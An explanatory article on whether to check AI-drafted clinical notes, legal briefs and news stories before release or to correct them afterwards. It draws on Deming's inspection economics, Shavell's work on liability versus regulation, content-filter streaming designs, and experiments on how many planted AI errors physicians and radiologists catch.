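# Pre-release gating and post-hoc correction in AI output pipelines

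## The two designs and where release happens

Pre-release gating and post-hoc correction are two ways to handle errors in text drafted by a generative AI model. Under pre-release gating, an output must pass a check, called a gate, before it reaches the people who will rely on it. Under post-hoc correction, the organisation releases the output first, then finds errors and fixes them, flags them or withdraws the output. Hospitals face this choice when an ambient AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation, drafts the clinical note. Law firms face it when a model drafts a brief, and newsrooms when a model drafts a story.

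The pipeline is much the same in all of them. A model produces a draft, which a person or a program may or may not check. The organisation then releases it, and from that moment others can rely on it. If someone later notices an error, a correction may follow, but errors can also go unnoticed for years or forever.

An escaped error is one that is still in the output at release, and its exposure time is the time from release to correction. Some errors are hallucinations, which are content the model invents, such as a court case that does not exist. Others are omissions, such as an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note leaves out. Omissions are hard to catch from the draft alone, because a checker can look up a citation on the page but won't notice a missing allergy without knowing that it should be there.

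Both designs involve checking, often by the same people using the same methods, but one checks before release and the other checks after. If a brief goes to court on Tuesday, a lawyer who looks up every cited case on Monday is operating a gate, while one who does this on Wednesday is looking for errors that have already reached the court.

### Variants of each design

The most familiar gate is full human sign-off, in which a named person reads and approves each output. An automated filter is a program that tests each output and blocks those that fail. Sampling takes less work than either, since someone checks only a chosen fraction of the outputs. A sampling audit before release is a gate for the outputs in the sample, but it gives only an estimated error rate for the rest. If that estimate is high, the organisation may hold the whole batch. An organisation can also sample after release to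 find errors to correct and to learn roughly how many remain.

Corrections vary mainly in who learns of them. With a correction notice, readers learn what was wrong. A silent edit fixes the text for future readers, but earlier readers still have the error and don't know the text has changed. Withdrawal removes the output from use, with or without an explanation.

Medicine has formal names for most of these. HL7, a standards body, maintains FHIR, a specification for exchanging health records between computer systems. HL7's *CompositionStatus* lists the states a clinical document can be in. The codes below are those relevant to gates and corrections.

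| Status code | Meaning | Place in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| partial | The content may be incomplete or unverified | Before the gate |
| final | An appropriate person has verified this version and plans no further work | Through the gate |
| corrected | Someone has changed a final document to fix an error | Correction |
| appended | Someone has added to a final document and left the existing text alone | Correction by addendum |
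| entered-in-error | The document was a mistake from the start, and the entire series is invalid | Withdrawal |
| deprecated | The document is withdrawn or superseded, and nobody should use it | Withdrawal |

The standard has no code for a silent edit, so any update to a final document belongs in a new version. Systems can also share a document early, while it is still partial, but HL7's *Resource Composition*, a draft of the specification's next edition, notes that many workflows make only final documents available.

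### The release point in medicine, law and news

A clinical note is released when the clinician signs it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the person responsible for a service in a US hospital to authenticate each entry about it in the patient's record. In its *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare insurance programme, required hospitals to have a method of making each author take a specific action to verify that the entry was accurate. A doctor could not authenticate an entry before it was transcribed. Failure to object within a set period did not count as approval, so an entry stayed unauthenticated until its author acted.

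By signing, the clinician also takes responsibility for text that someone else wrote. When a scribe has documented the visit, CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024) does not require the scribe to sign. The treating clinician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. The passage does not mention AI, but the arrangement fits an ambient AI scribe reasonably well, since the software drafts the note and the clinician vouches for it.

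Changes made after the signature should be traceable. Under the 2009 guidelines, hospitals were to demonstrate how their electronic records prevent alterations once the author has authenticated an entry. Under the 2024 manual, readers should also be able to identify the date and author of any later correction, and the change should be permanently visible. CMS calls this best practice and tells its reviewers not to refuse payment over a lapse.

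A signature is a good but imperfect marker of release, because people sometimes act on drafts. The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) says in *FAQ Topics* (2021), where it explains the federal rules on sharing health records, that a draft note may be unsuitable for sharing until someone finalises it. But if anyone uses the draft to make decisions about the patient's care, the rules cover it. A nurse who changes a dose because of an unsigned draft is, for practical purposes, relying on a released document.

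Lawyers sign a brief and then file it, and filing is the better release point because a lawyer can still discard a signed brief before the judge and the opposing side receive it. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an attorney to sign each brief for a represented client. By presenting the brief to the court, the attorney certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Rule 11 also allows some correction after filing. An opponent seeking sanctions must normally serve the motion on the lawyer and allow 21 days to withdraw or correct the brief before filing the motion with the court. A judge who raises the matter independently need not wait.

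In news, release is publication, and the gate is whatever editing comes before it. A single story may have several releases, such as a phone alert, a web page, a printed edition and a copy sent to other outlets, and some are much harder to take back than others. An editor can change the web page in seconds, but thousands of people may already have read a false alert, and many of them will never open the story. Silent edits are also easiest in news, because the publisher controls the copy that most later readers will see.

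### A gate for one party, too late for another

Once a clinician signs a note, it has passed that clinician's gate. The next doctor to see the patient receives the note after its release and can only ask for a correction if it contains an error. The same is true for the patient.

A clinical note can reach readers very soon after it is signed. OpenNotes, a group that promotes patients' access to their records, says US federal rules require providers to offer that access "without delay", subject to listed exceptions. The Texas hospital system Houston Methodist told its staff in late 2021 that finalised notes would go automatically to patients' online accounts unless the provider entered an exception. It would also share them through Care Everywhere, a network for exchanging records between health systems. In an arrangement like this, the signature is the last routine check before a note is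 released to both the patient and other health systems.

Once copies exist, a correction has to reach each of them. In the FHIR design, one clinical text can be the source of a series of documents, each a copy that does not change. HL7 describes a note written about the wrong patient, with the mistake discovered only after someone has used the note. The author's system then marks the original as entered in error, and systems that hold copies should remove the data from routine use. Some clinical systems can neither remove wrong information from a patient's record nor warn the next reader about it, which HL7 calls unsafe.

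The same check can be post-hoc correction for one document and pre-release gating for another. A doctor who goes through the medication list with the patient before prescribing is too late to stop an error in the old note, but can keep it out of the new prescription. A judge who looks up the cases in a brief is correcting the lawyer's document and gating the court's own ruling. The same is true of a newspaper that checks an agency's story before reprinting it. So a claim that "a human checks everything" means little until one knows which document's release the check comes before. The simplest convention is to treat a document as released when it is signed, filed or published, and to count anything done to it afterwards as correction.

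### The same choice inside a chatbot

The choice also arises on a scale of seconds. Chatbots commonly stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. If the cloud company that hosts the model runs a content filter over the text, it has to decide whether to make the user wait for the filter.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both designs. By default, the service collects text in a buffer, filters it, and releases it only if it complies with the policy, so the user sees the answer arrive in chunks. With the alternative setting, the Asynchronous Filter, the service sends text immediately, word by word or in smaller pieces, while the filter runs in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops. Microsoft guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or roughly 160 English words, which the user may already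 have read by then.

The application's developer has to write the code that removes those words from the user's screen when the late signal arrives. The service reports how far the filter has got, so the application can tell how much of the displayed text is still unchecked. In a sample in Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends the first words one at a time, and only afterwards reports that the filter has detected protected material in a stretch of text that ends at character 1,056.

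Microsoft recommends the default setting for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any application that cannot retract text. It suggests the asynchronous setting for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, where speed matters more and the developer can arrange for redaction. Late detection can also reduce the customer's legal protection, because text that the filter flags retroactively as protected material might not qualify for Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers.

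Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers much the same two designs. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the service scans every chunk before the user sees it. In asynchronous mode, the service sends chunks immediately and, if the scan flags one, blocks those that follow. This mode does not support masking of sensitive information, which would be of little use after the user had read it. Developers can also adjust how often a gate checks the output. For software agents built on the same platform, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters, and a longer interval means larger chunks and fewer checks.

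Users complain about even a delay this small. AI SDK, a toolkit for developers, has a help page called *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* for people whose Microsoft-hosted model streams slowly and in big chunks. One of the remedies it lists, suggested by users, is to switch to the asynchronous filter. The gate causes the slowness, and this switch replaces it with a correction system.

A gate can also stop working without anyone choosing to remove it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes and returns unfiltered text. The response includes an error message, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. Developers who don't check won't know when text has skipped the filter. The hospital rule works the opposite way, since a doctor's silence does not count as approval.

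The example is only a partial model for notes and briefs, because these filters look mainly for hateful, sexual or violent content, text about self-harm, and copyrighted material. A note can give the wrong drug dose without containing any of these. The closest thing to a hallucination check is an optional detector that flags statements the user's source documents do not support.

### What the comparison turns on

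Which design is better in a given case depends on four quantities. One is the harm an escaped error causes, which falls on whoever relies on the output and often not on the organisation that released it. In a visit summary, a missing allergy can kill the patient, while a misspelt street name does almost no harm.

A pre-release gate delays correct outputs along with faulty ones. If a hospital holds every note for review, the next doctor may have to wait for an accurate note they need that night. Post-hoc correction avoids this delay, but it releases faulty notes before they are corrected.

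The catch rate, written *s*, is the share of erroneous outputs that a check finds and fixes. If 100 drafts contain errors and the reviewer fixes 70 of them, *s* is 0.7 and 30 faulty drafts are released. A gate with a low *s* causes the full delay but stops few errors, which is a concern when tired or trusting reviewers approve drafts without checking them carefully. Checks after release also have a catch rate, which depends on whether anyone is looking for errors.

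The last quantity is how much of the harm a correction can undo. It tends to shrink as exposure time grows and copies spread, but it depends mostly on what people did before the correction. If a clinic adds a missing allergy to a note before anyone has opened it, the correction undoes nearly all the harm, but once a patient has taken a drug prescribed from that note, the correction fixes the record and can't undo any harm from the drug.

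## When checking everything is worth its cost

Factories faced this choice long before AI. A manufacturer that buys parts can test each one on arrival, or it can build them all into the product and repair whatever fails. W. Edwards Deming gives a rule for choosing between them in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis* (1986). The break-even error rate is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of the repair that a bad part causes later. Inspecting every part is cheaper if the share of bad parts is above that rate, and inspecting none is cheaper if it is below.

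One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, and found one or two bad ones in 10,000. The engineer in charge thought the company didn't need statistical quality control because it inspected everything. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost $30, or 100 times as much as the test, so testing would break even only if 1 circuit in 100 were bad. At the actual rate, testing cost nearly 30 cents per circuit more than it saved. With 60 circuits in a set, the waste came to $17.76, almost a tenth of the cost of making the television.

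The rule is to inspect either everything or nothing, because every part has the same chance of being defective and so whichever option is cheaper for one part is cheaper for all. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultant's newsletter, teaches this with a pack of cards. Players deal 15 cards to represent parts and treat clubs as defective, so a quarter of the parts are bad on average. If inspection costs $1 per part and a later repair costs $10, the break-even defect rate is 1 in 10, and inspecting everything costs about $20 on average, compared with about $42 for inspecting nothing. If inspection costs $2 and repair costs $5, the break-even rate is 4 in 10, and inspecting everything costs about $40, compared with about $29 for inspecting nothing.

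### What Deming's rule assumes

Deming makes four assumptions. The rule covers one kind of part at a time. The factory tests the finished product before it leaves. A bad part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. The supplier provides spares to replace the bad parts.

The final test is the hardest of these to apply to text. A television with a bad circuit fails on the bench, but a clinical note with a missing allergy looks like any other note, and the only later check is a reader who may not notice. Deming's strict definition of a bad part is more useful. He says that if inspectors reject a part that would have caused no trouble later, the company has not yet defined what it means by "defective". Similarly, an error rate for drafts that counts misspelt street names along with wrong doses will make review look more valuable than it is.

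Deming also requires the error rate to be stable, or at least to stay on one side of the break-even rate. He warns companies not to use the "do not inspect" rule unless they know their past error rates. Even then, a company should keep checking some of what arrives, with separate records for each supplier, so that it notices trends. A hospital whose software vendor updates the model is in much the same position as a factory with a new supplier, because last month's error rate may no longer apply.

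In a stable process, a sample from one batch gives no information about the rest of that batch. Suppose every draft has the same independent 5% chance of error. If one batch's sample contains four errors and another's contains none, the unread drafts in both batches are equally likely to contain errors. Holding the first batch and releasing the second would achieve nothing. The samples are still useful for estimating the error rate and noticing when it changes.

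Deciding batch by batch whether to inspect makes sense when quality varies widely between batches, a condition Deming calls chaos. He cites rules of thumb for this case from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral dissertation. The rules are to inspect everything if a later repair costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than 10 times as much. In between, the rule is to test 200 items and inspect the rest of the batch only if the sample contains a defect. A $5 review that guards against a $1,000 loss falls in this middle range.

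### Adding missed errors and later corrections

Reviewers of text miss errors, and a later correction may undo only part of the harm. Both can be added to Deming's rule with ordinary expected-cost arithmetic, although the resulting formulas are an extension and not Deming's own. They need six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a draft contains a consequential error.
- *s* is the catch rate of the review.
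- *c* is the cost of reviewing one draft, including the cost of delay.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody ever corrects.
- *r* is the share of *L* that later correction avoids.
- *k* is the cost of a correction.

Both *r* and *k* are averages over all escaped errors. An error that nobody notices counts as zero in both, so a newsroom that perfectly corrects the errors it learns of, but learns of only half, has an *r* of at most 0.5.

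| Design | Expected cost per draft |
|---|---|
| Correction alone | p[(1 − r)L + k] |
| Gate alone | c + p(1 − s)L |
| Gate, then correction | c + p(1 − s)[(1 − r)L + k] |

Subtracting one row from another gives the most that a review can cost and still be worth doing. A gate alone beats correction alone when

c < p[(s − r)L + k]

and adding a gate to an existing correction system pays when

c < p·s·[(1 − r)L + k].

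If the review catches everything (s = 1) and later correction neither helps nor costs anything (r = 0 and k = 0), both conditions reduce to c < pL. This is Deming's rule, p > c/L. In Deming's factory the later loss is itself a repair bill, so one could instead set r = 1 and count the whole bill as k, with the same result.

In this invented example, one draft in 20 contains a consequential error (p = 0.05), an uncorrected error costs $1,000, and a correction costs $10. The table shows the most it is worth paying to review one draft.

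| Share of loss that correction avoids (r) | Catch rate (s) | Gate added to correction | Gate instead of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/3 | $15.17 | $12.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $40.95 | $40.50 |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | $1.83 | Nothing |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $4.95 | $0.50 |

If a reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute, the added gate is worth up to about fifteen minutes of review per draft in the top row and less than two minutes in the third. In this example, *r* affects the gate's value more than the catch rate *s* does. Raising *s* from one third to 0.9 makes the gate 2.7 times as valuable, while lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.1 makes it about eight times as valuable. So an organisation that considers how good its reviewers are, but not what its corrections repair, may be overlooking the larger factor.

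The last column applies to organisations that use either review or correction, but not both. When corrections avoid 90% of the loss and reviewers catch only a third of the errors, replacing correction with review is a mistake even if the review is free.

In a real case Deming describes, whether checking is worth its cost depends on the catch rate. William Latzko, then at the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, supplied the figures. Checking a transaction in one department cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500 on average, and at best one transaction in 1,000 contained an error. The break-even rate is one error in 2,000 transactions, so Deming recommends checking everything. But he adds that a checker in this kind of work may find only half the errors, or two thirds at best. With one error in 1,000 transactions, a checker who finds half the errors saves an average of 0.001 ×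 0.5 × $500 = 25 cents per check, which equals the cost of the check. A checker who finds two thirds saves about 33 cents.

Deming's remedy was to have two people do the same calculation separately, each from a clean copy, and let a machine compare the results. Two people rarely arrive at the same wrong figure. This works well for numbers and could work for the doses and dates in a note, but not for whole summaries, because two good summaries of the same consultation will differ in nearly every sentence. Having a second person approve what the first has already approved is a weaker substitute. Deming warns that inspectors may agree only because one of them is afraid to disagree.

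### When the gate changes the other numbers

The formulas so far leave out false alarms, which take time to resolve and may make a correct draft worse. Suppose a reviewer wrongly challenges one correct draft in 10, and resolving each challenge costs $20. Since 95% of drafts are correct, this adds 0.95 × 0.1 × $20, or $1.90, to the average cost of reviewing a draft. That is a small fraction of the value of a gate worth $15, but it is more than the entire value of the gate worth $1.83, so that review would lose money.

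False alarms accumulate when a program makes many small checks. If a filter examines 20 statements in a draft and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones, independently of each other, it will hold back 64% of error-free drafts. To compare a cheap test with a more trustworthy one, Deming advises running both on the same 200 items and counting the disagreements in each direction, because a missed defect and a wasted good part have different costs. An organisation could do the same with an automated filter and a careful human reader before relying on the filter.

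A cheap test can save money if it almost never passes a bad item. Deming describes running the cheap test on every item and the expensive test only on the items it rejects. If the tests cost 10 cents and $1.20, and the cheap test rejects 40% of items, this saves 62 cents an item, about half the cost of running the expensive test on everything.

The catch rate may also change when the model improves. Deming observed that inspectors are especially likely to miss defects when they are rare, and psychologists have since studied this tendency as the prevalence effect. Suppose a better model cuts *p* from 5% to 1%, and reviewers who used to catch 90% of errors now catch half. The number of drafts that leave review with an error stays at 5 in 1,000. The added gate, worth $41 a draft when *r* was 0.1, is now worth about $4.55, compared with $8.19 if the catch rate had stayed at 90%.

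A gate can also lower *r*. Readers who believe a document has been checked have less reason to look for errors, so the errors the reviewer misses may survive longer. In the case where corrections avoid 90% of the loss and the reviewer catches a third of the errors, the expected loss without the gate is $5.50 a draft. If the "reviewed" label makes readers less careful and *r* drops to 0.5 for the remaining errors, the expected loss rises to $17, excluding the cost of the review. In this example, even a free gate does harm if *r* falls from 0.9 to about 0.84.

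The damage is much smaller where corrections were achieving little. With an *r* of 0.1, the same reviewer is worth $15.17 a draft if readers stay alert and $11.83 if they stop making useful corrections. This gives some reason to be wary of a weak gate where correction already works well, such as on a web page with many attentive readers.

### Delay grows faster than the workload

Part of *c* is delay, which depends on how busy the reviewer is. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer who takes drafts in order of arrival, with arrivals and review times varying at random around steady averages. The average time a draft spends in the system, waiting and under review, is

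1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in drafts per hour. A reviewer who can check 20 drafts an hour needs three minutes for each. At 16 arrivals an hour, a draft takes 15 minutes to get through, most of it spent waiting. At 19 an hour, it takes an hour. At 20, with the reviewer working at exactly the average rate of arrival, the queue has no stable length and keeps growing.

The average understates the delay caused by sending the reviewer another draft, because each extra draft also holds up the drafts behind it. At 16 arrivals an hour, one more draft adds about 1.25 hours to the total time drafts spend in the system, and at 19 it adds about 20 hours. If holding a draft for an hour costs $1, the extra draft at 19 arrivals an hour costs $20 in delay alone, which is more than the $15 that a review with a one-third catch rate was worth in the best case.

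Deming's all-or-none rule assumes that inspecting one part doesn't make the next more expensive to inspect. In a busy queue, each review does make the next more expensive, so it can be cheapest to review some drafts and release others, even if all of them carry the same risk. If the risks differ, the organisation would do better to choose which drafts to review, which is the idea behind item-by-item routing.

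In real queues, unlike in the model, drafts arrive in bunches at the end of a clinic, and a reviewer who falls behind can read faster. Reading faster shortens the queue but probably lowers the catch rate, so an organisation that measures only turnaround time may think it has solved the problem.

### Safety rules before harm, liability after it

Economists have studied a similar choice in the law, between regulating a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt and letting victims sue afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Steven Shavell names four factors that decide between the two: how much the authorities and the private parties each know about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and the administrative costs.

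Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyzes the first three of these mathematically. In his model, each party knows how much harm it might cause and decides how much to spend on care. The regulator knows only the distribution of possible harms, so it sets a single standard, which is too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability lets each party adjust its care to its own risk, but the incentive to take care is weaker if the party might escape a suit or if the harm exceeds its assets.

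In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party, and the best uniform standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard if parties own $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a suit, but the standard does better if they own $60,000 and the chance is 50%. Using both is usually better than using either alone, and the standard can then be lower. In the 90% case it falls to $70, because the threat of a suit makes most parties spend more than that anyway. In the 50% case the threat is too weak to help, and the best standard stays at $86.12. In the published version of the model, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell stresses that neither method is necessarily better and that society generally gains from using both.

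Shavell's point about the chance of escaping a suit applies almost directly here. He describes harms that are hard to trace, that appear years later, or that are spread over so many people that no single victim finds it worth suing. The harm from an omission in a clinical note can be hard to trace and can take years to appear. If nobody connects a bad outcome with the missing line, the note stays uncorrected, and *r* is low however quickly the clinic responds to the complaints it does receive.

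Inability to pay is a looser analogy. A company with $60,000 that does $100,000 of harm leaves $40,000 uncompensated, much as a late correction leaves part of the loss in place. But money can sometimes compensate for harm that correcting the text can't repair, so a low *r* is not equivalent to an inability to pay.

As for knowledge, a hospital that orders five minutes of review for every document is in the position of Shavell's regulator. It will spend too long on routine letters and too little on complicated discharge summaries, while the clinician who saw the patient has a better idea of which documents need more time. This favours leaving the clinician some discretion. But the clinician may not use it well, because Shavell's parties know their own risks and a clinician may not know where the model tends to fail. Shavell also considers parties who underestimate a danger, and the case for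 a prior standard is stronger if the regulator knows something about the danger that they don't. A hospital's technical staff, who see errors from thousands of notes, may have that knowledge.

After-the-fact methods look best on administrative cost. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, imagines a law that restaurants must install sprinklers. Verifying that a restaurant has them costs $500, and a restaurant with sprinklers has a 1% chance of a harmful fire. Investigating only after a fire therefore costs an average of $5 per restaurant, compared with $500 for inspecting every one. Since investigations are rare, each can also be far more thorough. A newspaper, for example, can spend a day on a story that drew a serious complaint, though it could never do so for every routine story.

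However, the sprinkler argument depends on deterrence. Shavell's restaurant buys a $2,000 system because without one it faces a 4% chance of paying $100,000 in damages. Investigating fires afterwards is cheap because the threat of investigation has already prevented most of them. Correcting a note doesn't deter the model that drafted it, and it influences the people who run the pipeline only if they bear some of the loss, which they often don't. In the example with an *r* of 0.1 and a catch rate of one third, review is worth $15.17 a draft to everyone concerned. If the organisation bears only a tenth of the loss and pays for the corrections itself, review is worth $1.67 a draft to it. A manager who honestly applies the formula to the organisation's own accounts will therefore check far too little.

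After-the-fact judgments can also be wrong. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistakes by courts make liability unpredictable, which can justify gathering information about risk in advance. Shavell notes that an accident may destroy the evidence of what precautions someone took. A clinic that deletes the recording of a consultation soon after the visit has a similar problem. A reviewer can compare the draft with the recording that day, but a month later may have only two people's memories to rely on.

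Shavell's case for using both methods, with a lower prior standard, holds up reasonably well for text. In the worked example, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors is worth $45 a draft if nobody makes corrections after release, but only $4.95 if corrections avoid 90% of the loss, so a lighter gate makes sense when correction is good. How good an organisation's correction is has to be measured, and studies of what happens after release give some idea of *r* in practice.

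### When a correction comes too late

For some errors *r* is close to zero, as when a patient has already taken the wrong drug, or a newspaper has named an innocent person as a murderer and a mob has acted on it. The condition for adding a gate then becomes c < p·s·(L + k), which does not depend on the speed of the correction system.

Even a poor reviewer can be worth paying for when an error would be very expensive. Suppose 1 draft in 1,000 contains an error that would cost $1 million, and the reviewer catches a third of these errors. Review is then worth about $333 a draft, enough to pay for more than five hours of work at a dollar a minute. The errors the reviewer misses still cost an expected $667 a draft, twice what review saves. The formula can therefore justify adding a gate to a pipeline that should not be running at all.

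The remaining options are to raise the catch rate with a second, independent check, to make the error less likely, or to stop using the model for that kind of document. Deming preferred prevention. He thought improving the process was the best solution for defects that are so expensive to detect that the customer finds them months later, such as those in chrome plating. For a discharge summary, this could mean copying the allergy list directly from the patient's record instead of having the model write it.

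The risk of irreversible harm is not always a reason to gate, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the doctor on duty gives a drug that a note still in the review queue would have ruled out, releasing the note in the morning does not help the patient. *c* should include that harm, and a hospital that counts only the reviewer's salary will hold notes it should have released.

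## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

The share of errors that reviewers catch is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many they missed, so researchers plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Many safety policies are based on the assumption that a person who checks AI output will find its mistakes, but AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that this is not always true.

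### Doctors checking replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles a real gate, reported in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*. They showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before "sending" it.

Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

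PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. That puts *s* at about one third, the same as for the weaker gate in the earlier worked example.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer found the error, which is a problem for hospitals that use edit rates to judge how carefully staff check drafts.

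All but one of the physicians had sent at least one faulty reply, but in the survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

The sample is small, so if 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true catch rate for that error could be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. The experiment also had no group that answered the same messages without AI, so it measures how well the gate worked, not whether the drafts made care worse. Some of these physicians might have missed the child's ketoacidosis even without an AI draft.

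*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several experiments with higher figures. In one, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and caught between 42% and 92% of them, with a mean of 61.8%. A missing word often makes a sentence read oddly, so it is easier to notice than a missing allergy.

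Fox and colleagues also note that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. It probably helped that the physicians could read the patient's message as well as the draft, since the message included the child's symptoms.

### Wrong advice and a dispute over its name

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from accepting AI errors. They ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

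The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The score covers the whole diagnostic argument, so it doesn't measure how many errors physicians caught. Flawed advice also made physicians less likely to put the right diagnosis first (76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%).

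The average probably understates how much a wrong recommendation affects someone who reads it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only half the cases in the flawed group had errors and that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the whole loss fell on the flawed cases, it was about 28 points per case, or about 40 if it also fell only on the physicians who consulted the chatbot.

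Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not automation bias. Both groups received advice from the same chatbot, and only its accuracy differed. Doctors who relied on a wrong textbook entry would presumably have scored lower too. To isolate automation bias, a trial would need another group that received the same wrong recommendations but believed they came from a human colleague. If that group followed fewer of them than the group that believed the advice came from ChatGPT, the difference would be automation bias. An unaided group would also show how many cases doctors get wrong on their own.

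The objection is sound, but it matters little to a hospital that wants to know how many errors reviewers will miss, since the wrong draft misleads the doctor either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If people defer to any fluent document, a course on the weaknesses of AI may do little, and the hospital should expect the same problem with notes that junior doctors draft. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. In a follow-up with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a package that included a reliability rating for each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

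Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, supply the missing baseline by having 46 physicians answer each dermatology question alone before seeing the AI's answer and its cited sources. The physicians could then change their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study used the model's natural mistakes rather than planted ones. In 48 decisions, the physician had initially been right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%).

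Physicians kept their own right answer much more often when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23). The numbers are small, and harder questions may have produced both the misleading citations and the changes of mind. Still, the pattern suggests that errors are hardest for a gate to catch when they come with plausible evidence. In a legal brief, for example, a real case that doesn't support the argument is probably harder to catch than an invented case, which a database search will expose.

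These physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas someone reviewing a finished draft usually has no earlier answer of their own to defend.

### Radiologists and pathologists

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

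| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong. A department that tests its reviewers only on good output could therefore conclude that junior and senior reviewers are equally accurate. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

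A more recent study by Taib and colleagues tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly marked a mammogram as clear, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they coped much better with false alarms. Readers can examine and dismiss the spot that a false alarm marks, but a false all-clear gives them no reason to look anywhere. A clinical note that leaves out a symptom is more like the false all-clear.

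Explanations of a model's predictions may not help reviewers much. In an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

The studies above all concern ratings and diagnoses, but *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested drafted text. Three radiology-trained readers wrote reports on 20 chest scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with AI drafts. The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with AI drafts and 0.38 with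 templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Those averages imply a better catch rate than Biro's. About 15 of the 30 AI drafts started with at least one planted error, and the 30 finished reports contained about eight significant errors in total. If all the planted errors were serious enough to count, the readers removed at least about half. They probably did better because they had the scan and interpreting it was their job, so they were redoing the original work rather than only reading the draft. But three readers are too few to establish much, and four of the study's authors work part-time for a company that sells radiology AI.

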